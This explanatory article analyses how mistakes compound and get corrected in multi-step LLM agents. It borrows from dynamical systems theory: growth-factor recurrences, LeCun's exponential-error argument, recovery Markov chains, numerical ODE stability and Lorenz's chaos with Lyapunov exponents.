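# Error accumulation and recovery in long-horizon AI agents: a dynamical systems view

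## Agents that work in many steps, and how an error can grow or shrink

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats the cycle until a task ends. In most current agents, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses the actions, and ordinary software carries them out by running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. Long tasks take many cycles. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a coding agent that could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request. Each result goes back into the model's input, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

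Error accumulation is the build-up of an agent's mistakes over a run, and recovery is their repair. Both have long been studied outside AI. People who compute planetary orbits or forecast the weather also work in many small steps, each starting from the slightly wrong result of the last, and they know a good deal about when small errors grow and when they shrink. They use the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of states that change over time according to a rule. For agents, the theory makes a general worry about long tasks more precise by defining two quantities that researchers could try to measure: the size of the new error at each step, and the effect of a step on existing errors.

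### The loop as a dynamical system

Suppose a coding agent has to turn a shop's sales export into monthly reports. Dates in the file have the day first, but in its third step the agent reads them with the month first, so 03/04 becomes the fourth of March instead of the third of April. The agent records the wrong format in its notes and then writes a script that produces a cleaned table. The script runs without crashing, but it drops rows with dates such as 25/04 as damaged, because there is no 25th month.

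By this point the mistake sits in several places. The state of an agent is everything on which its next step depends: the context (the text the model currently has as input), any memory that outlasts the context, the files, and the world outside, such as a database or a colleague's inbox. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define a trajectory as the alternating sequence of states, actions and observations in one run, and they stress that the agent sees only part of the state. One can write the step from one state to the next as

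x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ξ(t)),

where x(t) is the state after t steps, u(t) is whatever arrives from outside, ξ(t) is chance (language models usually pick their words partly at random) and f is the update, meaning the model and its surrounding software together. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses this form to describe how false content lingers in an agent's state.

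Accumulated error, e(t), is the distance between the actual state and the state that a correct run would have reached by then. Two things feed it at the next step. The new step may itself contain a flaw, so that it lands some distance ε from where a correct step from the same starting point would have landed. This is the one-step error. But the starting point was already off by e(t), and even a flawless step from there leads somewhere other than the correct run, at a distance of L times e(t). The number L is the growth factor. Adding the two parts gives

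e(t+1) = L e(t) + ε.

This is an upper limit, reached only in the worst case, because the two parts can cancel. In the sales example, ε is a new error, such as a wrong column name. L describes how the old date error grows or shrinks while the agent does otherwise good work. L is below 1 if the next job is to compare monthly totals with the shop's accounts, because the agent will find the date error in the process. It is above 1 if the next job is to build a forecast on the cleaned table, because the agent will copy the date error into a second file.

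### Three regimes

Starting from no error, the recurrence gives ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After n steps the sum is

e(n) = ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply nε when L is exactly 1. An error present at the start adds Lⁿ e(0). With ε = 0.01, three values of L that look close together lead to very different runs:

| Growth factor L | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Part of the 100-step total due to the first step |
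|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 | 125 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at ε/(1 − L), here 0.1. Mathematicians call this contraction. When L is exactly 1, old errors stay the same size and the total rises in a straight line. When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially. L also affects whether early or recent errors contribute most to the total. At step 100, the last ten steps account for about 65% of the error if L = 0.9, while the first ten account for about 61% if L = 1.1.

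So a more accurate agent gains very different amounts in the three cases. Halving ε halves the ceiling when L is 0.9, and when L is 1 it doubles the number of steps before the total reaches 1, from 100 to 200. When L is 1.1 it moves that point from step 26 to step 32. (A figure like 1,378 has no literal meaning on a scale with a maximum, such as the share of tests that fail. There the formula holds only while the error is small.)

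Several papers on language models use the same recurrence. *AOI* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system for computer operations, derives the ceiling ε/(1 − L) for its own loop, but it assumes that the loop contracts, so whether real loops do remains open. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) bounds the total influence of one error on all later tool calls by α/(1 − βB), where α measures how strongly a response reacts to earlier errors, β how slowly that influence decays and B how far the calls branch. For β = 0.7, it puts the effective reach of an error at about nine steps. The bound rules out exponential growth only while βB stays below 1, which also has to be checked for the system in question. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) replaces L with a matrix, so an error can shrink in one direction and grow in another.

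*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) proposes recording the error at each step of many free-form runs and regressing the next step's error on the current one. In the notation above, the slope estimates L and the intercept estimates ε. The paper also points out that when L is below 1, the error can fall to zero in the long run, and a permanent floor remains only if harmful updates keep arriving.

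### When any mistake ends the task

A stricter model ignores the size of errors and assumes that any mistake fails the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the probability of success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. They see this as encouraging, because a gain in step accuracy that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

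The pessimistic view is better known and comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University (NYU). LeCun presented it on 24 March 2023 in a debate that NYU announced as *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). The argument concerns autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each token depending on those before it. All possible texts form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a fixed chance of leaving the smaller tree, the chance that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. In posts after the debate, which Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves with notes in Japanese, LeCun conceded that training can lower the chance of error per token but denied that it can remove the exponential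 decline. In the slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) still called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign".

The algebra is right. The argument depends on two assumptions, that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them.

LeCun conceded in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence between steps is "a very strong assumption". Without it, the success rate of long tasks can be very different even when average step accuracy is the same. Suppose every step succeeds in half of an agent's tasks, and each step succeeds 98% of the time in the other half. Average step accuracy is 99%, but 100-step tasks succeed about 57% of the time, instead of the 37% that independence would give, because all the errors fall in the harder half. Dependence can also lower the success rate. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls as a run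 goes on.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the formula also gives every token the same weight. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. If 90 tokens in 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the whole text is right about 40% of the time, compared with roughly one time in 23,000 if every token carries that risk. With a fixed 9% share of key tokens, the decay is slower but still exponential. The gentler curves in the paper require the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, a hypothesis that Arbuzov and colleagues do not fit to data.

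### Adding recovery

LeCun's definitions partly assume that errors can't be repaired. Once a token leaves the tree of correct answers, every continuation is wrong by definition. But if an answer can contain a slip, correct it, and still count as correct, then the slip never left the tree, and the relevant probability is the much smaller chance of a mistake that nothing later can undo. Under that reading, the coding agent's misread date is harmless to the final result as long as the original export survives. The serious mistakes would be deleting the export or mailing the report to the shop's owner.

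In an early criticism, a commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise with length. Another participant replied that generated text still drifts away from the human text on which the model trained, and that good behaviour so far from familiar text can't be assumed. In the Fridman interview, LeCun responded similarly to the idea that models are pulled back towards truth. He said that training can cover the questions most people ask, but the space of possible prompts is far too large to cover. The disagreement is about whether recovery works in unfamiliar states, which the formula cannot settle.

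Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing the formula with a chain of two states, good and bad. At each step an agent in the good state falls into the bad one with probability q, and an agent in the bad state returns with probability r. The chance b(t) of being in the bad state then follows

b(t+1) = (1 − q − r) b(t) + q.

This is the earlier recurrence with a probability in place of a distance, 1 − q − r in place of L, and q in place of ε. With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the growth factor is 0.89. The chance of being in the bad state settles at 0.01/0.11, so in the long run the agent is in a good state about 91% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, it enters the bad state about nine times and stays there for ten steps on average. Its chance of making no mistakes in that time is 0.004%.

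Both numbers describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on the task. Nine excursions are acceptable when the agent is writing a program that only has to pass its tests at the end, provided that each recovery also repairs the work done in the meantime, but they are not acceptable when it is making a sequence of 1,000 bank transfers.

Most real tasks contain some of each kind of step, so it is useful to add a third state for permanent failure. Wang and colleagues work through such a chain with illustrative numbers, using a 3% chance per step that a run becomes contaminated and a 5% chance per step that contamination becomes permanent failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed permanently after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, the figure is about 60%. Recovery only slows the loss, because a run can fail permanently each time it is contaminated.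 At the same rates, only about 1% of runs remain after 1,000 steps.

Real agents can recover from errors unaided, but how often they do so varies with the type of task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined errors in recorded runs and found that agents corrected 659 of 1,202 (55%) in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, but only 66 of 201 (33%) in web tasks. The agents typically recognised an error within about one step, but correcting it could take much longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. A single recovery rate r is therefore a rough average over errors that are easy to undo and errors that an agent notices but cannot fix.

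### What the analogy requires

The recurrence is meaningful only if an agent has a state, a distance between states, and an update whose effect we can compare from two nearby states. We can define all three for planets and weather models, but doing so is harder for agents.

The state is hard to observe in full. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* presents its equation only as an interpretation, because outsiders have no access to the true state of a deployed system or to the rule that changes it.

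Measuring distance is a bigger difficulty, because text and software have no natural measure of it. For code, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) suggests counting failed tests or edits, but these two measures can give opposite results. The script with the wrong date format may fail every test even though it is only two characters away from the right script, while a full rewrite can pass every test even though every line is different. Since L is a ratio of distances, the same run can look stable by one measure and unstable by the other.

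Researchers often represent prose as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, used embeddings to study loops in which each output becomes the next input. With the same model, repeated paraphrasing settled into a stable region, but repeated negation never settled. This suggests that the growth factor is a property of the whole loop, including its instructions, and not of the model alone. But Tacheny measured how similar the texts were to one another, not whether they were right, so a sales agent that repeated the same wrong date format in every summary would also count as settling. Tacheny also notes that the classical stability theorems require limits on how strongly the update reacts to small changes, and that nobody can verify such limits for a language model.

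Comparing updates from nearby states is difficult in language models because they choose among discrete tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning runs that began from almost identical internal states. The distance between the runs shrank while both produced the same tokens, then jumped when one token differed. No single L describes both phases, and the paper concludes that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust overall estimate of the rate of divergence. Random sampling can also make two runs from exactly the same state diverge, so a fair comparison has to fix the randomness or average over many runs.

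The two-state chain avoids the problem of distance because it needs only a test that sorts states into good and bad. Such tests often exist for software. But the chain treats a misread date in one script and the same misreading in twelve files as the same bad state, although the second takes much more work to fix.

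## Error growth in numerical integration

Numerical integration means solving differential equations in small steps, usually by computer. Each state is a list of numbers and each update is a formula, so the distance between two states and the effect of a step on that distance can be defined exactly, which is hard to do for agents. Mathematicians could therefore prove where the one-step error and the growth factor come from. Their proofs also show which conditions an agent would have to meet for the same results to hold.

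### Local and global error

A differential equation, y' = f(y), gives the rate of change y' for every state y. Few such equations have solutions that anyone can write down as a formula, so a computer has to move forward from a known starting state. The simplest procedure is Euler's method, which treats the rate as constant for a short time h, the step size:

Y(n+1) = Y(n) + h f(Y(n)).

Y(n) is the computed value after n steps, and y(t) is the exact solution. For the equation y' = y, with a starting value of 1 and a step size of h = 0.1, the first step gives Y(1) = 1.1. The exact value is y(0.1) = 1.1052, which is higher because the rate rises during the step. The second step gives 1.21 instead of 1.2214. About half of this 0.0114 error is new, and the rest is the first step's error, which has grown by about a tenth.

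Numerical analysts call the error made in a single step the local error and the total distance from the exact solution the global error. These correspond to an agent's one-step error and accumulated error.

One can bound the global error by carrying each local error forward to the end of the run and adding up the results. *Error Estimation and Convergence for RK Methods*, a section of Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner's textbook on differential equations, describes two ways to do this. One follows the exact solutions that start from the computed points, and the other follows the numerical method itself. For an agent, the first means handing the damaged state to someone who works flawlessly from then on, and the second means letting the same agent continue. A careful accountant who took over the sales export with the misread dates might find the problem within minutes, while the agent builds ten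 more files on it. Experiments that differ in this choice could therefore measure very different growth factors for the same mistake.

### The classical bound

The bound needs a limit on how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. The Lipschitz constant K is the smallest number for which

|f(y) − f(z)| ≤ K |y − z|

for all states y and z in the region of interest. (Textbooks usually write it as L, but L already stands for the growth factor.) It follows that the distance r between two exact solutions grows at a rate of at most K r.

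Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the distance. If r' ≤ K r, the product r(t) exp(−Kt) has the derivative exp(−Kt)(r' − K r), which is never positive. The product therefore cannot rise, and r(t) is at most r(0) exp(Kt). Lecture notes from NC State University use this argument to show that a small change in the problem leads to only a small change in the solution. If new errors also enter at a steady rate δ, the same argument gives

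r(T) ≤ r(0) exp(KT) + δ (exp(KT) − 1)/K.

For Euler's method, Süli (2020), in *Numerical Solution of Differential Equations I*, derives the bound step by step. Over one step the exact solution moves by h f(y) plus a remainder of at most ½h²M, where M is the largest size of the second derivative. Subtracting Euler's formula leaves

e(n+1) ≤ (1 + hK) e(n) + ½h²M.

This is the basic recurrence for agents with L = 1 + hK and ε = ½h²M. A run to time T takes T/h steps. Since 1 + hK is at most exp(hK), a run that starts without error ends with

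e(T) ≤ (hM/2) (exp(KT) − 1)/K.

With Euler's method, halving the step size makes each local error about four times smaller but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves. For y' = y, the error at time 1 falls from 0.125 with h = 0.1 to 0.065 with h = 0.05. A method of order p has local errors proportional to h to the power p + 1 and a global error proportional to h to the power p. Euler's method has order 1, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the rates at the beginning and end of each step, has order 2. In one of Süli's examples, the error after four steps of 0.1 is about 0.02 with Euler's method and about 0.00005 with the trapezoidal rule.

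The same arithmetic would justify breaking an agent's task into smaller subtasks only if the error per subtask falls faster than the subtask's size. Suppose L is 1 and each subtask is split in half. If this halves the error per subtask, the total error stays the same, but if the error hardly depends on subtask size, the total nearly doubles. Halving the step in Euler's method cuts the error per step by about a factor of four because the exact solution is smooth, and agents have no comparable guarantee of smoothness.

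The bound also requires a finite K, the kind of limit that, as Tacheny points out, nobody can verify for a language model.

### Errors that shrink

The equations y' = y and y' = −y both have K = 1, so the classical bound has the same growth factor for both. An initial error of 0.001 grows to 22 by time 10 under the first equation and shrinks to 0.00000005 under the second. For Euler's method on y' = −y, with a starting value of 1 and steps of 0.01, the error bound at time 10 is 110, about 50 million times the actual error.

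Iserles and Söderlind (1993), in *Global Bounds on Numerical Error for Ordinary Differential Equations*, call the classical error bounds much too large for most systems of practical interest. They attribute this to the Lipschitz constant K, which represents the effect of disturbances poorly. K measures how strongly a difference between two states affects their rates of change, but not whether the effect pushes the states apart or pulls them together.

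The one-sided Lipschitz constant μ keeps the direction. For a single quantity it is the smallest number for which

(f(y) − f(z)) (y − z) ≤ μ (y − z)².

The left side is positive when the two solutions are moving apart and negative when they are approaching each other. So μ is 1 for y' = y and −1 for y' = −y, and the distance between two solutions is at most exp(μt) times its initial value. For systems of linear equations, y' = Ay with a matrix A, the corresponding quantity is the logarithmic norm. Higham (2022), in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, defines it as the limit of

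(‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h

as h falls to zero, where I is the identity matrix. Euler's method multiplies an existing error by I + hA at every step, so μ is the rate at which the growth factor of a very short step departs from 1.

Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in his 1958 thesis. According to *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (Söderlind, 2006), he wanted error bounds that distinguish forward from reverse time. Reversing time turns y' = −y into y' = y. A bound that ignores the direction of time must cover both equations, so it must grow.

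Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner prove their error bound with either constant in the exponent. If μ is negative, the bound levels off, as the basic recurrence does when L is below 1. For y' = −y with steps of 0.01, the bound never exceeds about 0.005, and the largest error in the run is about 0.002.

A researcher testing an agent's sensitivity therefore has to compare where the original and altered runs end up, as well as how much the agent's next actions change. If altering one line in a coding agent's context changes its next actions a lot, K is large, but the reaction could either repair an error or spread one. It may be a repair if the altered line reports a failed test, but it spreads the error if the line is a wrong note about the date format.

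A negative μ must hold for every pair of states in the region, but an agent may meet that condition for only some errors. For example, it may reliably fix errors that crash a script but leave errors that cause no visible failure.

Even in a stable system, errors can grow before they fade. Higham notes that the logarithmic norm sets the initial rate of growth, while the eigenvalues of A (the rates along its independent directions) determine the long-run behavior. In the system y₁' = −y₁ + 10y₂, y₂' = −y₂, an initial error of 0.1 in y₂ alone causes an error in y₁ that grows to 0.37 before fading. Similarly, a wrong column name can break several files before tests lead an agent to repair them all. A growth factor estimated from the first few steps would then exceed 1 even though the run recovers completely.

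Viswanath (2001), in *Global errors of numerical ODE solvers and Lyapunov's theory of stability*, constructs a system in which any initial disturbance dies out, yet the accumulated error grows exponentially at certain times. The system alternates between shrinking and growing phases, and an error introduced just before a growing phase is amplified without having been shrunk first. So if a mistake planted in an agent's first step disappears, an experimenter can't assume that a mistake made halfway through will too.

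Viswanath also proves that errors grow more slowly for some common kinds of motion. They stay bounded when a solution settles at a stable resting point, and grow only linearly with time when it settles into a stable cycle. The system corrects errors that push the state off the cycle but not errors in timing, so the computed solution gets steadily further ahead of or behind the true one. An agent might similarly format every weekly report perfectly while carrying a wrong opening balance from one week to the next.

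### Why accurate steps are not enough

Dahlquist joined the Swedish Board of Computer Machinery in 1949 and worked with BESK, which was briefly the world's fastest computer. Björck, Gear and Söderlind recall in their *Obituary* (2005) of him that calculations had by then become too complex for people to understand directly, and new anomalies were frequent. Some of these anomalies came from multistep methods, which save work by reusing values from earlier steps.

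Dahlquist (1956), in *Convergence and stability in the numerical integration of ordinary differential equations*, explained when such methods fail. Wanner (2006), in *Dahlquist's classical papers on stability theory*, describes how the paper begins with the explicit two-step formula of the highest possible order, which turns out to be useless. *Zero-stability of multistep methods* gives it as

Y(n+1) = −4Y(n) + 5Y(n−1) + h (4f(n) + 2f(n−1)),

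where f(n) is the rate at step n. Its order is 3, so for small steps its local errors are far smaller than those of Euler's method.

The error grows even for y' = 0, whose solution is constant. If the two starting values are exactly 1, the formula keeps returning 1. If the second is 1 + d, the next deviations are −4d, 21d, −104d and 521d, and from then on each is about −5 times the last. An error in the sixteenth decimal place, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, reaches 1 in about 24 steps. Smaller steps make the error larger, because the computer needs more of them to cover the same time.

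Dahlquist's equivalence theorem states that a consistent multistep method converges to the exact solution if and only if it is zero-stable. A method is consistent if its local error, divided by h, goes to zero as the steps shrink. It is zero-stable if small changes to the starting values never grow beyond a fixed multiple of their original size, however many steps cover the interval. One can check zero-stability from the formula alone. Dropping the terms with h from the formula above and substituting Y(n) = zⁿ gives z² + 4z − 5 = 0, with roots 1 and −5. A zero-stable method has no root larger than 1 in size and no repeated root of size exactly 1, so this formula is not zero-stable.

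Stability also limits how accurate each step can be. A zero-stable explicit method that uses k past values has order at most k. The useless formula uses two past values but has order 3, so it cannot be zero-stable.

Anyone who ranks agents by single-step accuracy could make the same bad choice, because the more accurate agent may also be the one whose loop multiplies errors. Only this warning carries over, because the theorem itself describes a limit in which the local errors go to zero, and an agent's error rate has no such limit. The root −5 comes from reusing earlier results, which may be relevant because an agent's context consists largely of its own earlier outputs. Whether this reuse harms agents has to be tested by experiment.

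### A bad procedure for an easy task

Convergence means that a method's error over a fixed time interval goes to zero as the step size does. At the step sizes used in practice, a convergent method can still amplify errors over a long run that the equation itself would damp.

The midpoint rule, Y(n+1) = Y(n−1) + 2h f(n), is zero-stable, but lecture notes from NC State University show that on y' = −y it has an error component that grows however small the step size. With h = 0.1, this component is about 22,000 times its original size after 100 steps, while the exact solution has fallen to 0.00005. Dahlquist was to present his analysis of this instability at a meeting in Freiburg in 1951. The day before the talk, the Swiss mathematician Heinz Rutishauser told him that he had found the same result.

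Euler's method can have the same problem on the equation y' = −50y, whose solutions fall towards zero very quickly. The formula becomes

Y(n+1) = (1 − 50h) Y(n),

so the growth factor depends on the step size. At h = 0.01 it is 0.5, and errors halve at each step. At h = 0.05 it is −1.5. From a value of 1, the rate is −50, so a step of 0.05 moves the value by −2.5, to −1.5. The next step goes to 2.25, and after 20 steps the value is about 3,300. Each step goes in the right direction and overshoots. UC Santa Cruz's *Absolute stability of numerical methods for ODEs* gives the condition for errors to shrink, which here requires a step size below 0.04.

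This can happen even when the local errors are small throughout. The equation y' = −50(y − cos t) has a solution that closely follows the slow curve cos t, and along it a step of 0.05 has a local error of only about 0.001. But the growth factor is still −1.5, and by time 1 the accumulated error is about 1.7, which is larger than the solution itself. Numerical analysts call such a problem stiff. Its solution changes slowly, so long steps would be accurate enough, but its fast damping forces an explicit method to take short ones. Wanner quotes Dahlquist's recollection that around 1960 everyone became aware "that the world was full of stiff problems".

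Implicit methods avoid the restriction by using the rate at the end of the step, so they must solve an equation for the new value. Implicit Euler multiplies errors on y' = −50y by 1/(1 + 50h), which is below 1 at every step size. *A Special Stability Problem for Linear Multistep Methods* (Dahlquist, 1963) defines a method as A-stable if, at any fixed step size, its solutions go to zero on every equation y' = qy whose exact solutions go to zero. Dahlquist proved that no explicit multistep method is A-stable, that no A-stable multistep method has an order above 2, and that the trapezoidal rule has the smallest error constant among A-stable multistep methods of order 2.

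So a growth factor above 1 in an agent's run may come from the task or from the way the agent works. No accurate method can make errors shrink on y' = y, because the exact solutions separate. On y' = −50y, a shorter step is enough to make them shrink. For example, an agent that manages a shop's stock might find it 20 units short. If deliveries take a week and the agent orders 20 more every day, the shop ends up with far too much, and the agent may then cancel too many orders. It would do better to correct by less or to count the orders already placed, even if its estimate of demand stayed the same. But the factor −1.5 for y' = −50y is constant only because the equation is linear. An agent that has just overshot may notice and react differently the next time, or it may get worse.

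### When steps are too small

Shorter steps cannot improve accuracy forever, because computers round. Ordinary arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so on values near 1 each step adds a rounding error δ of around 10⁻¹⁶, however short the step is. Dahlquist's 1963 paper puts rounding and truncation error (the part that comes from the formula) into a single term of the recurrence. Doing the same for Euler's method turns the bound into

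e(T) ≤ (hM/2 + δ/h) (exp(KT) − 1)/K.

The first part falls as h gets smaller and the second rises. They balance at h = √(2δ/M). With M = 1, this is a step of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and below it the bound gets worse again. The trapezoidal rule's truncation part is proportional to h², so its best step is much longer, at around 8 × 10⁻⁶, and its bound there is hundreds of times lower. (This is the worst case. In practice many rounding errors cancel.)

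Agents also make errors that do not depend on the size of the step. Each handover to a new context, summary of earlier work or tool call can lose or distort something, even when the step is tiny. If the rest of the error in each step shrinks faster than the step does, an intermediate step size is best. If it shrinks only in proportion, smaller steps gain nothing and add handovers, so in this simple model with L = 1 the largest steps are best. One would have to measure which case applies to a given agent, and the answer could differ between writing code and reading contracts.

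### Adaptive step-size control

Modern programs estimate the local error at every step and adjust the step size accordingly. Notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describe the usual estimate. The program takes the same step from the same point with two methods, of orders p and p + 1, and treats the difference between the results as the error of the less accurate one.

If the estimate is within a tolerance chosen by the user, the program accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the result, goes back to the last accepted value and tries a smaller step. It can calculate how much smaller, because the local error is proportional to h to the power p + 1:

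new h = 0.9 h (tolerance/estimate)^(1/(p+1)).

The 0.9 is a typical safety margin. After an easy step, the same formula lengthens the next one.

On y' = −50y with a starting value of 1, a step of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, Euler's method gives −1.5 and a second-order method gives 1.625. The estimated error is 3.125, so the program rejects the step. The step-size formula gives a new step of about 0.0025, for which the two results differ by 0.008, and the program accepts it. As the solution shrinks, the steps lengthen until they pass 0.04, where errors start to grow. The error estimate then rises, and rejections bring the step size back down. This keeps errors from growing unchecked without any test for stiffness, but the program takes many more steps than the almost flat solution seems to need.

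Checks and retries in agents resemble rejecting an integration step and trying a shorter one, but they lack some of what makes that procedure work. Rejecting a step in numerical integration wastes only computing time, because the program still has the old value and nothing outside it has changed, but an agent that has sent an email cannot undo that step. Shortening an integration step also eventually brings its error below any reasonable tolerance, unless rounding error dominates first. An agent that retries with a smaller subtask may fail for the same reason as before, such as a wrong date format that is still in its notes.

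The error estimate detects an error only to the extent that the two results do not share it. Both methods use the same f, so if someone has typed the equation wrongly, the results agree closely and the program accepts every step of a solution to the wrong problem. This weakness matters even more for agents. Two attempts by the same language model at reading the sales export may agree on the month and the day and both be wrong.

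Step-size control also limits only the local error. Most programs do not try to control the global error, and few estimate it. How much this matters again depends on whether errors shrink. Chow and Van Vleck, in *A Shadowing Lemma Approach to Global Error Analysis for Initial Value ODEs*, observe that the local error is a good estimate of the global error in many stiff problems, where one-sided Lipschitz constants apply. But on y' = y, an error of 0.001 that passes the check at the start grows to 22 by time 10. An agent can likewise pass a test with a small tolerance at every step and still end with a large error, if its later work multiplies the errors the test allowed. Detecting this requires comparing the final result with something other than the steps that produced it.

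## Error growth in chaotic systems

Chaotic systems are a closer comparison for agents than y' = y, where errors grow but the solution also grows without limit. An agent's state is bounded, since at worst every test fails. The states of a chaotic system are bounded too, but nearby states still separate exponentially, so the length of a useful forecast grows only slowly as measurements improve.

### Lorenz's three equations

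The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a model of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

X' = −10X + 10Y,

Y' = 28X − Y − XZ,

Z' = XY − (8/3)Z.

X is the strength of the circulation, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. The equations have no random terms. Lorenz solved them in time steps of 0.01, on a computer that took about a second per step. The fluid reversed direction at about step 60 and then kept circulating the same way until about step 1,650, with slowly growing swings in strength. After that it reversed at irregular intervals and did not settle down in the 6,000 steps he computed.

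Lorenz proved that this kind of irregularity implies instability. Suppose a bounded path keeps returning close to states it has visited before. If the path were stable, then after a close enough return it would retrace its earlier course almost exactly from then on, so it would be nearly periodic. A path that keeps returning but never becomes nearly periodic must therefore be unstable, and two imperceptibly different states can develop into very different ones. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

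Lorenz's output also shows how fast the separation is. He noted the peak value of Z in each circuit and found that one peak almost exactly determines the next. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the peaks roughly follow the rule

M(n+1) = 2M(n) if M(n) is below ½, and 2 − 2M(n) if it is above.

Both halves of the rule double a small error in M with each circuit. In Lorenz's table, a circuit takes about 0.75 time units on average once the irregular reversals have begun. An error that doubles every 0.75 time units grows at a rate of ln 2/0.75, or about 0.92 per time unit.

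### The Lyapunov exponent and the predictability horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ is this rate of growth, averaged over a long run:

λ = (1/t) ln(e(t)/e(0)),

where the initial error e(0) is vanishingly small and t is very large. For Lorenz's system λ is about 0.906, close to the estimate from the peaks.

In a process with discrete steps, λ per step is the average of ln L, where L is the factor by which a step multiplies the error. Nine steps with L = 0.9 and one with L = 5 multiply an error by 1.9 in total, so errors grow in the long run even though most steps shrink them. Nine steps with L = 1.05 and one with L = 0.5 reduce an error to 78% of its original size, so one good check in ten steps can make up for nine steps that each increase the error slightly.

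A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state has coordinates, and λ usually means the largest. The three in Lorenz's system are about 0.906, 0 and −14.6. The zero exponent describes timing errors, which shift the state forwards or backwards along its own path. The negative exponent is larger in magnitude than the positive one, so any small volume of states shrinks by a factor of about 860,000 per time unit. A cloud of slightly different starting states therefore becomes extremely thin as it grows longer.

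As long as the error is small, it grows as e(0) exp(λt). Setting this equal to a tolerance Δ and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e(0)).

With a tolerance of 1, an initial error of 0.001 gives a horizon of 7.6 time units in Lorenz's system, and an error of 0.000001 gives 15.2. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only 7.6 units, or about ten circuits. Even with a perfect starting state, rounding on a computer soon adds an error of about 10⁻¹⁶, which reaches the tolerance after some 40 units. The logarithm is also why halving ε in the earlier example with L = 1.1 delayed failure by only six steps.

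The horizon depends on the error growth rate λ. As Lorenz (1975) pointed out, the theorem about irregular paths guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate. Meteorologists have mostly estimated it by running a model from two similar states and treating one run as the truth, as Lorenz (1982) describes. These runs show how an existing error grows, but they leave out the new errors that an imperfect model adds at every step.

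### Saturation and uneven growth

Exponential growth ends when the error is about as large as the attractor, the set of states the system moves among in the long run. In Lorenz's system, X and Y vary over a few tens of units. Two runs that far apart differ as much as two states picked at random from the attractor, and their distance then fluctuates around a constant level. Including this plateau when fitting λ gives too low a value.

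Error also plateaus in systems that shrink errors, at the ceiling ε/(1 − L). Reducing the per-step error ε distinguishes the two cases. If L is below 1, halving ε halves the ceiling. In a chaotic system, the plateau stays at the same height but arrives later by ln 2/λ. So if an agent's error has stopped rising, the agent may be correcting its mistakes, or its work may already be about as wrong as it can get.

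Before saturation, the rate of error growth varies along the path. According to Lorenz's stability equations, small errors near steady circulation grow at a rate of about 0.09, a tenth of the long-run average. Near the state of rest the rate is about 11.8, because a slight push there decides which way the fluid starts to turn. A forecast that starts near steady circulation can therefore last much longer than the average horizon, while one that passes close to the state of rest can fail almost at once. Errors in an agent's work may grow just as unevenly. A small misunderstanding may hardly matter while the agent is renaming variables, but matter a great deal when it chooses which of two files to treat as the original.

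To describe a limited stretch of a run, one uses the finite-time exponent. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, defines it over K steps as

(1/K) ln σ,

where σ is the greatest factor by which all K steps together can stretch a small error. This is usually much less than the product of the greatest factors of the single steps, because an error leaves one step in a direction that the next step may stretch less.

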